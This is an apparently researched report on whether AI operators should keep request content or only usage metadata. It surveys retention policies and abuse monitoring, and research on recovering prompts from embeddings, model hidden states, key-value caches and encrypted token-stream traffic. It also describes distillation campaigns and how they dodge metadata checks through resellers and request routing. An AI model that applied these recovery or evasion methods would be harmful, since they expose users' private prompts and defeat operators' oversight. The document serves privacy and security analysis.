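# Whether Compute Operators Should Retain AI Request Content or Only Usage Metadata

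## Who runs AI models and what records a request leaves

A company that runs an AI model for other people receives what they type and sends back what the model produces. It can keep that text, or delete it and keep only a record of which account used which model and when. The choice affects how well the company can catch people who misuse its models, and how much private writing it holds if something goes wrong. Several companies may face this choice over the same request, since one may own the machines, another may sell access to the model and a third may have built it.

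### Inference, prompts and tokens

Developers train a model on large amounts of data. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on treating AI computing as a tradable commodity, describes training as a one-time cost for the developer and inference as a cost that recurs every time someone uses the model.

The prompt is everything that goes into the model for one request. It includes the user's words and usually much that the user never sees, such as standing instructions from the application's maker, earlier turns of the conversation, the text of attached files or web search results. The output is what the model produces. The prompt and output together make up the request content.

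Models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per token, so a 75-word message takes about 100 tokens. Operators count and charge for both input and output tokens. The output count can be much higher than the visible answer suggests, because some models generate "reasoning" tokens that the user does not see, and OpenAI bills these as output. Token counts are typical usage metadata, meaning records about a request that do not state its content. Other examples are the account, time, model and network address. These are clearly metadata, although the line between metadata and content is not always clear.

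One question from a person can also produce many requests. A single interaction with an AI agent that works in steps might trigger 50 inference calls in the background, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). Each call has its own prompt and can leave its own entry in the operator's records.

### Three kinds of compute operator

A compute operator is a company that runs the hardware on which AI models answer requests. Some operators only rent out machines. CoreWeave, an American operator, defines its service in one contract as "bare metal infrastructure," meaning that the customer gets the computers and runs its own software on them. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta bars CoreWeave from accessing, using or sharing what Meta stores or creates on the machines, except as the service or the law requires. It also does not require CoreWeave to check that data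 for material subject to special legal rules.

Such a firm still keeps many records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, used interviews and published privacy policies to identify them. They include customers' names, card details and network addresses; the hardware each customer ordered and the hours of use; and the machines' power consumption and the traffic between them. Some firms also record how busy each chip is. The list does not include customers' code and data, because providers typically design their systems so that they cannot inspect or retain them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, states that no mechanism exists for anyone to log in to the host computers behind its rented machines or to read those machines' memory. In a presentation, AWS (2026) extended the claim to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models,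 and added that its service terms contain the same restriction. From the records it keeps, a machine-rental firm can probably tell that a customer is running a model at scale and not training one, but it cannot pick out a single request. Its power records would look much the same whether ten thousand people were asking for recipes or for malware.

A host may also run models behind an interface, so that a customer's program sends a prompt to an address and gets an output back. AWS's service of this kind is called Bedrock, and Microsoft's is called Foundry. The host's software has to handle the prompt in readable form, so the host could keep it. The model's developer may not be able to. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls, so the developers see neither the logs nor the customers' prompts.

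Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also serve their own models directly. When they do, they hold the prompts, run the safety checks and write the rules on what to keep. They may still depend on other companies' hardware. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it serves its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google.

Google fills all of these roles. It rents out machines, hosts models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and serves its own Gemini models, and its logging rules depend on the model. Google may log prompts to its ordinary models once an automated check has found suspicious activity, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. It logs every prompt and response for outside models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, unless the developer has approved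 an exemption. Anyone writing a rule for Google would therefore have to specify which service it covers.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant in her firm's software to summarise a contract. The software adds its own instructions and the contract's text, encrypts the request and sends it to a model host. At this stage the content is in memory on her device and her employer's servers, and the employer may also save it to disk. Anyone who administers those systems could read it.

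The bundle arrives at a gateway, the first machine on the operator's side that can decrypt it. The gateway may belong to another company. Cloudflare, a network company, decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's American and European regional addresses. The gateway needs the content only until it passes it on, but the operator usually records that the request came in. AWS turns on its activity log, CloudTrail, when a customer creates an account, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. OpenAI's promise to store a customer's content in a chosen region does not cover "system data", its term for account details, usage statistics and similar records that contain no customer content.

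The request then passes through a safety classifier, a program that scores text for signs of misuse. Microsoft runs several such checks, which differ in what they store. A live filter scores the prompt and the output as they pass and keeps neither. An automated review, often by another language model, looks for recurring abuse and does not store the text either. Human review uses a separate data store, where Microsoft employees can open prompts only if its system has flagged them or if they form part of a suspicious pattern. Employees can retrieve these prompts only by request number, from secured workstations and with a manager's approval. The classifier's score is a derived signal, a record that the operator computes from content. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold such scores alongside the prompts and responses.

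The model then reads the whole prompt and computes a large set of numbers from it, called the key-value cache, which it uses to generate the output token by token. The model itself keeps nothing afterwards, which is why Microsoft calls its models "stateless". The operator may keep the cache after the request ends, because reusing it saves computation when a later prompt begins with the same text. OpenAI may keep it in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a cache that is held in memory by default and, for some models, also uses disk when memory runs out. Google's customers can turn off the disk cache or all caching. The cache is derived from the prompt but can't be read directly as text. OpenAI lists its cache among the limitations on "zero data retention" (ZDR), a provider's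 commitment not to store request content after processing.

The output goes back through the filter to the employee. If she asks a follow-up question, either her firm's software resends the earlier turns or the operator supplies them from a saved conversation, because the model does not retain them. Even a short wait can lead an operator to store text on disk. When a customer runs a long request in the background on OpenAI's system, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so that the customer's program can collect it.

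Billing comes last and needs the least information, just an account, a model and token counts. Operators' finance staff can work from those without seeing the contract. But a log can store content alongside these figures. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that customers can switch on and that AWS writes to the customer's own storage. A sample entry gives the time, the account, the caller's identity, the model, 25 input tokens and 150 output tokens. It also has fields for the full prompt and the full response. Without those two fields and any free-text tags the customer has added, the entry would be ordinary usage metadata.

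### Processing, retaining, reading and disclosing

Arguments about AI logs often fail to distinguish between processing, retaining, reading and disclosing content. Processing here means only the computing that produces and checks an answer, though European data protection law uses the word for all four acts. Retaining means keeping the content after sending the answer. Reading means that a person looks at it. Disclosing means passing it to someone outside the company, such as a court or the model's developer.

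AWS's settings for Bedrock customers follow nearly the same division. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS processes requests under the mode "none" without writing their content to persistent storage. Under "default", it may retain content if the model requires it. Under "aws_review", AWS staff may also read the content. A fourth mode used to indicate sharing with the model's developer, but AWS now treats it as a legacy setting and shares nothing under it.

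An operator can store requests without letting its staff read them. Anthropic retains all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for a period, but by default none of its staff can read them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A few approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a log that they cannot alter. When three bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, limits on when engineers could look at users' conversations made the cause harder to find, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Willison drew attention to that admission.

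Disclosure is often the hardest of the four for a customer to determine. CoreWeave states clearly that it may give information to a government body under a binding court order or subpoena, and that it will warn Meta first where the law allows. But for Claude Fable 5 on Google's cloud, Anthropic writes that retained data stays with Google, while Google Cloud writes that customers must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic. One of the two pages may be out of date, but a customer cannot tell from them which company could read a prompt.

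### Choice, contract and legal duty

Operators also retain content for different reasons, and the reason determines who could stop the retention. OpenAI keeps its default abuse-monitoring logs largely by its own choice, and it can exempt customers from them. A customer who switches on AWS's invocation log also chooses to keep a record.

Contracts can take much of that choice away. Anthropic requires retention for access to the models listed in its *Covered Models*, including on other companies' clouds. AWS therefore stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, whereas for most OpenAI models it stores only what a classifier has flagged, as its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains. AWS tells customers that they always control their retention policy. They can set the mode to "none", but Claude Fable 5 then returns an error unless they have an exemption. Contracts can also require deletion.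 CoreWeave must delete Meta's data on request after their agreement ends, subject to the law.

OpenAI and CoreWeave each make an exception to their deletion rules when the law requires longer storage. Lawmakers have long required banks and telephone companies to keep certain records for investigators, and *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a similar duty for compute operators, centred on records of who used how much computing power.

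### The question and two plain answers

Should compute operators retain request content, or only usage metadata?

One argument for retaining content, at least for a while, is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. Anthropic argues that espionage and extortion campaigns can also be detected only when its classifiers examine many requests together. Operators can compare requests this way only if they have kept the text.

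The other answer is that usage metadata should be enough. If an operator keeps everyone's prompts, they can leak, a court can order the operator to hand them over, and the operator can find new uses for them, even though most of the people who wrote them have done nothing wrong.

Customers have pressed the second view with some success. Microsoft lets certain customers opt out of storage and human review, partly because some have no right to let Microsoft keep the data. It acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate. In November 2026, Anthropic still retained data by default for Mythos and Fable 5.1, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. Willing (2026) reported that Anthropic was retreating from compulsory retention after complaints from businesses, though the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

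Some policies fall between retaining all request content and retaining only metadata. An operator can keep only the requests that a classifier has flagged. Anthropic is introducing an option for customers to hold the retained data in cloud storage they control, and OpenAI offers automated safety monitoring to customers with zero data retention.

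## The line between request content and usage metadata

Operators that promise not to store "content" can still store anything they classify as something else. Not all operators define content the same way, so the same promise can cover different data.

### Three classes of record

The distinction is fairly simple for telephone calls. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) treats content as the substance of a communication and metadata as all other information about it, such as the parties, the time and the duration. A phone company can record who called whom without listening to the call.

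AI operators have more trouble separating content from metadata, because they can make new records from the text while they process it. If metadata meant everything except the text, a one-line summary of a prompt would be metadata. An operator could then summarise every conversation and still promise that it kept no content.

Treating derived signals as a third class solves most of this problem. Derived signals are everything the operator computes from the content, such as a classifier's flag, a category label, a summary, an embedding or a hash. Request content is then only the model's input, including the results of any tools it used, and its output. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A hash is a short code that a formula produces from a text or file. The same input always gives the same code, but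 nobody can run the formula backwards.

The classes still overlap a little. An operator has to split up the text to count its tokens, so a token count is strictly a derived signal. Operators treat it as metadata because they bill by it and because it usually reveals very little about the text.

### One request as three records

Suppose a woman uses a letter-writing app one evening. Her father has Parkinson's disease, and she wants to ask his employer for shorter shifts. She attaches a letter from his neurologist. The app's maker sends the request to a model host, which could keep any of these records (all the details are invented):

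| Class | What the host could keep |
|---|---|
| Request content | The app's standing instruction to write politely and briefly; the woman's message, with her father's name, his illness and his employer; the full text of the neurologist's letter; the finished letter to his manager |
| Usage metadata | Account: letterapp-prod. Time: 18 November 2026, 21:42:07 UTC. Model: general-large. Tokens: 1,180 in, 290 out. Latency: 6.4 seconds. Network address: 203.0.113.24. Cost: $0.0053 |
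| Derived signals | Misuse score: 0.02 out of 1. Labels: health, employment. Summary: "Letter asking an employer to shorten shifts for a parent with Parkinson's disease." An embedding of 1,536 numbers. A hash of the attached file |

The metadata row alone would show that a letter-writing app sent roughly 900 words one evening and got about 220 words back. The network address belongs to the app's server, so it would not lead to the woman. Someone who had only the derived signals would learn about the illness, the shifts and nearly everything else except the names.

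### How two operators define metadata

OpenAI defines its "system data" mostly as records without customer content. Its examples include user profiles, billing information, support requests and the "structured output schema". A schema is a form that a customer gives the model to fill in, with field names the customer chooses. If a clinic's schema had a field called "hiv_status", anyone who saw it would know what the clinic was asking about its patients, though not the answer for any of them.

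Boundless, which sells access to models running on other companies' machines, publishes a list of the fields it records for each request: the model, the counts of input, cached-input and output tokens, the time, the cost, and the key and team billed. It deletes these records after 90 days. Customers can check the list against their usage page, which shows the same fields.

A published list is easier to judge than a definition by exclusion, because a customer can go through it field by field. But some of Boundless's fields reveal more than they appear to. A high cached-input count means that a request began with the same text as a recent one, so someone reading the records could tell that a customer had returned to the same document. Boundless also stores the names that customers give their keys, and a customer might well name a key after a confidential project. The list covers only Boundless's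 own service, and Boundless warns that there are limits to what it can promise about machines it doesn't own.

The two companies also leave different things unexplained about signals derived from request content. Boundless does not list any. OpenAI describes the classifier scores in its abuse-monitoring logs as "metadata derived from" customer content. When it exempts a customer's content from those logs, it does not state whether it also leaves out the scores, which could matter to a customer with zero data retention.

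### Testing a record by what someone could infer from it

Field names are a poor guide to any of this. A better test is how much of the content a holder of the record could infer. To apply it, one has to specify who holds the record and what they already know, and then ask how much better they could guess the content with the record than without it. Information theory has an expression for this quantity:

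I(C; R | K) = H(C | K) − H(C | K, R)

The amount a record reveals about a request's content is H(C | K) − H(C | K, R), where C is the content, R is the record, K is what the holder already knows, and H is uncertainty in bits. The result is zero if the holder learns nothing about the content from the record, and H(C | K) if the holder can reconstruct the content completely. Nobody can calculate this exactly for real prompts, but researchers can estimate it by trying to reconstruct text from records and counting how often they succeed.

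Several items that operators might log as metadata do badly on this test. An operating system treats a file's name as metadata, but a name such as "biopsy_result_final.pdf" reveals the subject of the file and perhaps of the whole conversation. A full web address often includes the words that someone typed into a search box. Shortening the address to the site's name helps, but even that name can reveal the subject if the site belongs to an abortion clinic or a bankruptcy lawyer.

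Tool-call names can reveal part of a request's content. When a model uses an outside program, such as a calendar or a search engine, the operator may log the program's name without what the model sent to it. A name like "get_weather" is harmless, but "draft_asylum_claim" reveals what the request is about. Even bland names can show what someone is doing if the operator logs thirty of them in order.

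System prompts, the standing instructions from an app's maker, are content by definition. But if an app sends the same instructions for every user, they reveal little about any one user beyond what the account name already shows. They become far more sensitive when the app adds the user's name, history and preferences to them, as an assistant with a memory may do.

These cases suggest a rough rule that operators should treat a field as content if a customer, user or model can write freely in it. A field that holds only a number or a value from a short fixed list can usually count as metadata. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, a paper on mass surveillance, criticizes the "liberal" use of the word metadata and gives this as one reason to doubt that surveillance limited to metadata is much less invasive.

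The test is harder to apply to derived signals. A good summary clearly fails because it is content in a shorter form. A yes-or-no flag for self-harm carries at most one bit, so it would pass a test that only counted bits, but it may reveal the fact that the user most wanted to hide. The test therefore has to consider whether a signal reveals particular sensitive facts, as well as how much of the text it preserves.

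A hash can reveal request content to some holders and not others. A hash of a long, unpublished letter does not reveal the letter to someone who lacks a copy, but someone who has one can hash it and confirm that the user uploaded exactly that file. Short texts are easier to recover because the holder can guess them. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, and one graphics card can hash all of them in under a minute and look for a match. Operators can make guessing harder by mixing a secret key into the hash, but this does not protect against anyone who has the key.

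The answer can also change over time. A record that nobody can decode today may become readable when someone invents a better method, which is roughly what happened with embeddings.

### Recovering text from embeddings and model states

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a program designed to recover text from its embedding. It challenged the belief, common among companies that store embeddings, that the original text is gone. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a study that set out to reproduce the results, the program guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and compares it with the stored one. It then uses the difference to correct the guess, and repeats the process.

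In its strongest reported setting, the program for reconstructing text from embeddings recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026). Elaasar and Lopes tried the program on newer commercial systems, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of instructions on health topics word for word, ignoring capitals and spacing. The rates were lower for embeddings from the French company Mistral, at 18.5% and 31.6%. Many of the failed attempts were still close to the original in meaning.

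The health figure should be read with care because the texts were general questions, often with a stock opening such as "What are the symptoms of", and not patients' notes. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that this repetition may have helped the attacks, and they trained each attack only once. An embedding has the same number of values for a long contract as for a short question, so the contract should be much harder to rebuild word for word. But many prompts to AI models are short questions, and an operator that deletes them but keeps their embeddings has kept a good part of the content.

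The evidence is stronger still for the model's own internal state. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a standard model starts with random parameters and is trained in the usual way, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final hidden state is zero. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same final hidden state.

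They then used this property to recover prompts from hidden states, which they call "the prompt in disguise". Their method runs candidate tokens for the first position through a copy of the model, keeps the one whose hidden state matches, and repeats this for each later position. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V possible tokens takes at most T × V trials, while guessing the whole prompt at once could take V to the power of T. On GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, they recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens.

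The method needs the hidden states at every position and a copy of the model. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), there is only one correct answer, and the remaining problem is computing it efficiently.

An operator will have all this, though an outsider rarely will. Operators often keep the key-value cache for a while after a request, as described above, and Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Shadow in the Cache* that the prompt can be rebuilt from it. They tested 1,000 real user conversations on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After studying how each model's cache behaved on their own prompts, they recovered the text almost perfectly from the cache of a single layer. They recovered nothing useful when they attacked a model using an unrelated model's parameters. A thief would therefore need both the cache and the right model, which the company running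 the model already has. Encrypting the cache, as OpenAI does, protects it from thieves but does not make it metadata, so a cached prompt is best treated as content with a short retention window.

Other customers may also learn something from a cache if the operator shares it between customers. According to *CachePrune* (2026), an attacker can send a prompt containing a suspected phrase and see whether the answer comes back unusually fast, which would mean that someone else had recently sent the same words. Luo and colleagues doubt that this is practical. Modern systems store the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, so the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 to the power of 16 possible blocks. This is a good argument that an attacker would struggle to read unknown text, but it is weaker when the attacker already has the wording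 of a document and only wants to know whether somebody uploaded it.

### What many small records reveal together

The evidence so far concerns derived signals. The best evidence on true metadata comes from telephones. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell built an app that collected the numbers, times and lengths of volunteers' calls and texts. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), more than 800 people supplied records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. Without recordings or the text of messages, the researchers used one person's calls to a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a heart monitor hotline to infer that the person probably had an irregular heartbeat. They also inferred that another participant probably owned a semiautomatic rifle.

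In *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata*, Mayer and Mutchler (2014) used two public directories, Yelp and Google Places, to look up the phone numbers that 546 participants had been in contact with. They identified only 18% of the 33,688 numbers, but this was enough to show that 57% of participants had been in contact with a health service, 10% with a legal service and 8% with a religious organisation. They also guessed participants' religion from the religious organisation each called most, and were right for 11 of the 15 whose religion they could check.

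Fifteen people is a tiny sample, and the researchers picked out the striking individual stories. They confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources but chose not to ask the participants behind three other stories. Even so, the study shows that the absence of words does not make metadata harmless.

The telephone inferences came almost entirely from knowing who was on the other end. A call to a heart clinic is probably about a heart problem, but a request to a general-purpose AI model could be about anything, and every user of the service contacts the same few models. The usage metadata of a general assistant should therefore reveal less per row than a phone bill. The difference shrinks when the account or model has a narrow purpose. If the app in the example served only people with Parkinson's disease, its name in the metadata row would reveal about as much as the clinic's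 number. Tool-call names and web addresses also identify the other party, which is another reason to treat them as content.

Removing names from location records does not make people anonymous. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Anyone who knew four places and times where a person had been could usually find that person's whole trace in the data, even without a name on it.

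Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million would be unique given four points. They could prove only a minimum of 22% with four points and 87% with five. They were testing critics' objection that people look unique only because the dataset is small. One estimate had put the share of unique people at about 1% in a dataset of roughly 20 million. To test this, they measured uniqueness in samples of increasing size, up to a million people, and modelled it for larger populations. The share also varies between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75% for mobile users in Shenzhen, China.

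A log of AI requests has times and network addresses, so people can probably be singled out in it much as they can in phone data. Suppose a company deletes the account names from its log but keeps a code number for each user. A colleague who remembers four occasions when someone used the assistant might well be able to find that person's code, and with it the metadata for every other request they made. This is an extrapolation from phones, but Farzanehfar and colleagues expect that in other detailed datasets, too, the share of people who can be singled out falls slowly as the dataset grows. The danger is greatest when the log also holds derived signals such as topic labels, because the colleague could then learn what the person's requests were about.

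Both kinds of inference need a record of each event, so they do not work on an account's monthly total, which omits individual times, addresses and contacts.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Other researchers have inferred content from traffic they could not decrypt, using much more detailed metadata than most operators need to keep. Their results are still sometimes cited as proof that AI metadata reveals the content of conversations.

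Many AI services send their answers one token at a time, so that the user can watch the text appear. Encryption hides each token but not its length. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used this to read answers from a distance. On services where each message contains all the text so far, the length of a new token is just the difference between two messages:

tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

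A huge number of sentences can fit the same list of lengths. Even a sentence with just two gaps, one for a four-letter noun and one for a five-letter noun, can be completed grammatically in 795,600 ways. Weiss and colleagues narrowed down the possibilities by training a language model to turn lengths into text, using examples of the target assistant's writing. The examples help because assistants write fairly predictably, especially at the start of an answer.

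In a test on the opening sentence or so of 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the attack reportedly recovered text very close in meaning for 29% and inferred the topic for 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents inside companies, gives slightly lower figures for the same attack, 27% and 53%. The attack got 14% of openings exactly right, and 0.3% of whole answers. But the topic often matters most, and the opening of an answer tends to repeat it.

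In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to infer only the topic of a conversation from encrypted traffic, and often succeeded even when a service sent several tokens together. They wrote 100 versions of a question on one sensitive subject, whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question that were not used in training.

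McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a more realistic setting, with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could catch at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. The projection is based on a much smaller test, and they advise caution about it. They tested only one topic, and real traffic is messier, but a real eavesdropper could also collect more training data and watch the same user for weeks.

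OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random padding to each piece of text. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think even this drop probably makes current versions of the attack impractical.

Later work has extended the method to AI agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites researchers who identified the model behind a stretch of traffic with 97.7% accuracy, averaged equally across models. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers 60,000 user interactions and 2,838 runs by teams of agents, and tests whether an observer who sees only some of the traffic can infer a team's task.

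All these attacks need someone on the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, who can see the individual packets. A metadata row with one total latency and one output count does not contain this packet-level information, and neither does a monthly total. But an operator could create it by logging the time and size of every piece of text it sends out. Engineers might want such a log to find out why a service is slow. Under the inference test, this log would be much closer to content than an ordinary row is, so a rule that lets operators keep "metadata" should exclude it.

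### When a token count is enough

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) showed in *Time Will Tell* that the number of output tokens, which ordinary billing records include, can reveal part of the content to an observer who knows the task.

Zhang and colleagues began with translation. Models split the same sentence into more tokens in some languages than in others, for example more in Hindi than in French. The researchers sent 1,000 sentences per language through a translation model and measured two ratios, the bytes of output per token and the bytes of output per byte of input. They then compared a user's requests with these profiles. Across three models, they identified the target language from among 10 to 13 languages with an average precision between 77% and 83%. For languages such as Chinese, Russian and Arabic, they were almost always right.

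The researchers also studied apps that sort texts into classes and explain the result. A model may, for example, write longer explanations for negative reviews than for positive ones. When the examples in the prompt increased this difference in length, the researchers could identify the class from GPT-4o's token count 87% of the time. When they estimated the count over the internet from response time alone, they identified the class about 75% of the time.

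A row of an operator's usage metadata would not always be enough to repeat this. The translation attack uses the length of the text in bytes, and many billing rows give only token counts. The observer must also know the task, although an account name often reveals it. If an app does only one thing, such as screening patients or grading asylum claims, a row with an exact output token count might reveal the decision in an individual case.

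Summing the rows by month would protect individual decisions, since someone could at most estimate the share of each kind from the total. But it might not hide a language. If one person always translates into Arabic, the monthly total has much the same ratios as a single request, with less random variation. A monthly total is safer than single rows only when it combines requests that differ in what someone wants to hide.

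## What misuse usage metadata can reveal

Operators that keep only usage metadata can still catch some serious misuse. There is good evidence that some misuse has an unusual volume, timing or pattern of accounts, which an operator can notice without reading any content. The case for keeping only metadata also relies on two claims that are only partly true: that operators already hold the necessary records because they bill from them, and that using those records to look for misuse therefore adds little intrusion.

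### Patterns in accounts, timing and place

If 300 new accounts pay with the same four cards and send requests from the same few network addresses, one organisation is probably behind them, and it may be using many accounts to avoid the limit on each. The shared cards are better evidence than the shared addresses, because many people can share an address. A company's employees may all appear under one address when they use its private network, according to Cloudflare. IPv4, the older addressing system, still carries about three-quarters of human web traffic and has too few addresses to give every device its own. An operator that bans everyone at a suspicious address could therefore cut off unrelated people.

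A stolen key, the password that a customer's program sends with each request, is often easier to spot. If a firm has sent 2,000 requests a day from one data centre for a year, and 200,000 a day suddenly arrive with its key from several countries, someone has probably stolen the key. The firm could also have launched a popular product, but the operator can ask, and the firm has good reason to answer quickly because it would otherwise pay the thief's bill.

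Automated extraction, in which someone collects a model's outputs in bulk, may run as heavily at night as during the day. A lot of ordinary software, such as a program that sorts a company's incoming email, also runs around the clock. Steady traffic through the night therefore shows little more than that a machine is sending the requests.

Operators can also use metadata to look for customers in places they do not serve. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A network address gives a customer's rough location, although the customer can hide it with a proxy, a machine that forwards requests under its own address. Metadata is well suited to enforcing rules about who may use a model, because those rules do not depend on what anyone asked.

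### Three distillation campaigns

The fullest published case concerns distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

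Anthropic does not separate its evidence into metadata and content, but most of it divides fairly easily:

| Company | Exchanges | Visible in metadata | Visible only in the text, or in signals derived from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods across accounts | Requests to write out reasoning step by step, grade answers against set criteria, and rewrite politically sensitive answers to suit a censor |
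| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of several types, with details matching senior employees' public profiles | A focus on coding, data analysis and computer use, and later attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half its traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release | A focus on coding and on coordinating tools |

The totals are huge, but they come to only about 670 exchanges per account. If each exchange was one call to the model, an agent that makes 50 calls per question would reach that number in 14 questions. Some accounts must have been much busier than others, but an operator that looked at accounts one by one could easily have missed many of them. The operator had to connect the accounts, which can be done through shared payment methods and synchronised timing, without any text. This is the best evidence in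 the case that metadata is useful.

The case is weaker evidence that metadata would have been enough. Anthropic mostly credits metadata with showing who was behind the accounts, and it does not explain what first made it suspicious. The signs of distillation it lists are a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training. An operator can count requests from metadata, but it needs the text, or labels computed from the text, to know their subject. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

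Resellers make distillation harder to identify from metadata. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Metadata might expose the whole network, but it would not necessarily show which requests were distillation. Anthropic could ban the network for using fraudulent accounts without knowing what each customer wanted, though it found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

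It is also unclear how much of the "request metadata" Anthropic describes was metadata in the sense used here. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers but does not name the fields it used. An email address from registration would count as metadata, while a name typed into a free-text field would be content under the rule suggested earlier.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its post includes no records that an outsider could check. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks in February, including one of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini.

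### The US agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

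The agencies recommend checks that need only metadata. They advise operators to compare an account's use with normal use for its subscription, since a team of developers may be sharing it. They also advise watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for traffic on the scale of a large business. But the agencies also want operators to look for malicious prompts, so they do not treat metadata as sufficient.

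They also describe ways around these checks. Some companies that resell access to many models automatically obscure information about their users, so the operator may see only the reseller. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, describes central systems that send each request to whichever service is available and has quota left. This spreads the campaign across several operators' records, and each operator may see only a share that looks ordinary.

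The agencies propose that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that competing companies have no established way to do this, and that the advisory does not specify who would organise it.

The agencies suggest that operators subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. SecureWorld warns that a large legitimate customer, or someone testing many models, could look much like a distiller. Such a customer might get worse answers for months and blame the model, so the mistake could be hard to detect. An operator should have more evidence than high volume before it alters anyone's answers.

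### Telling training from inference

A firm that rents out bare machines has no prompts or token counts to examine. It may still want to know whether a customer is training a model or only running one, because many proposals to regulate AI would restrict large training runs or require companies to report them. Under test conditions, researchers have mostly been able to tell the two apart using physical measurements.

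In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into NVIDIA's chips, including those for power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They trained a classifier to decide from these readings whether each run was training a model, and it was right 98.2% of the time. The method works partly because training takes more computation than answering requests. After processing a text, a model in training also has to calculate how to change its parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text.

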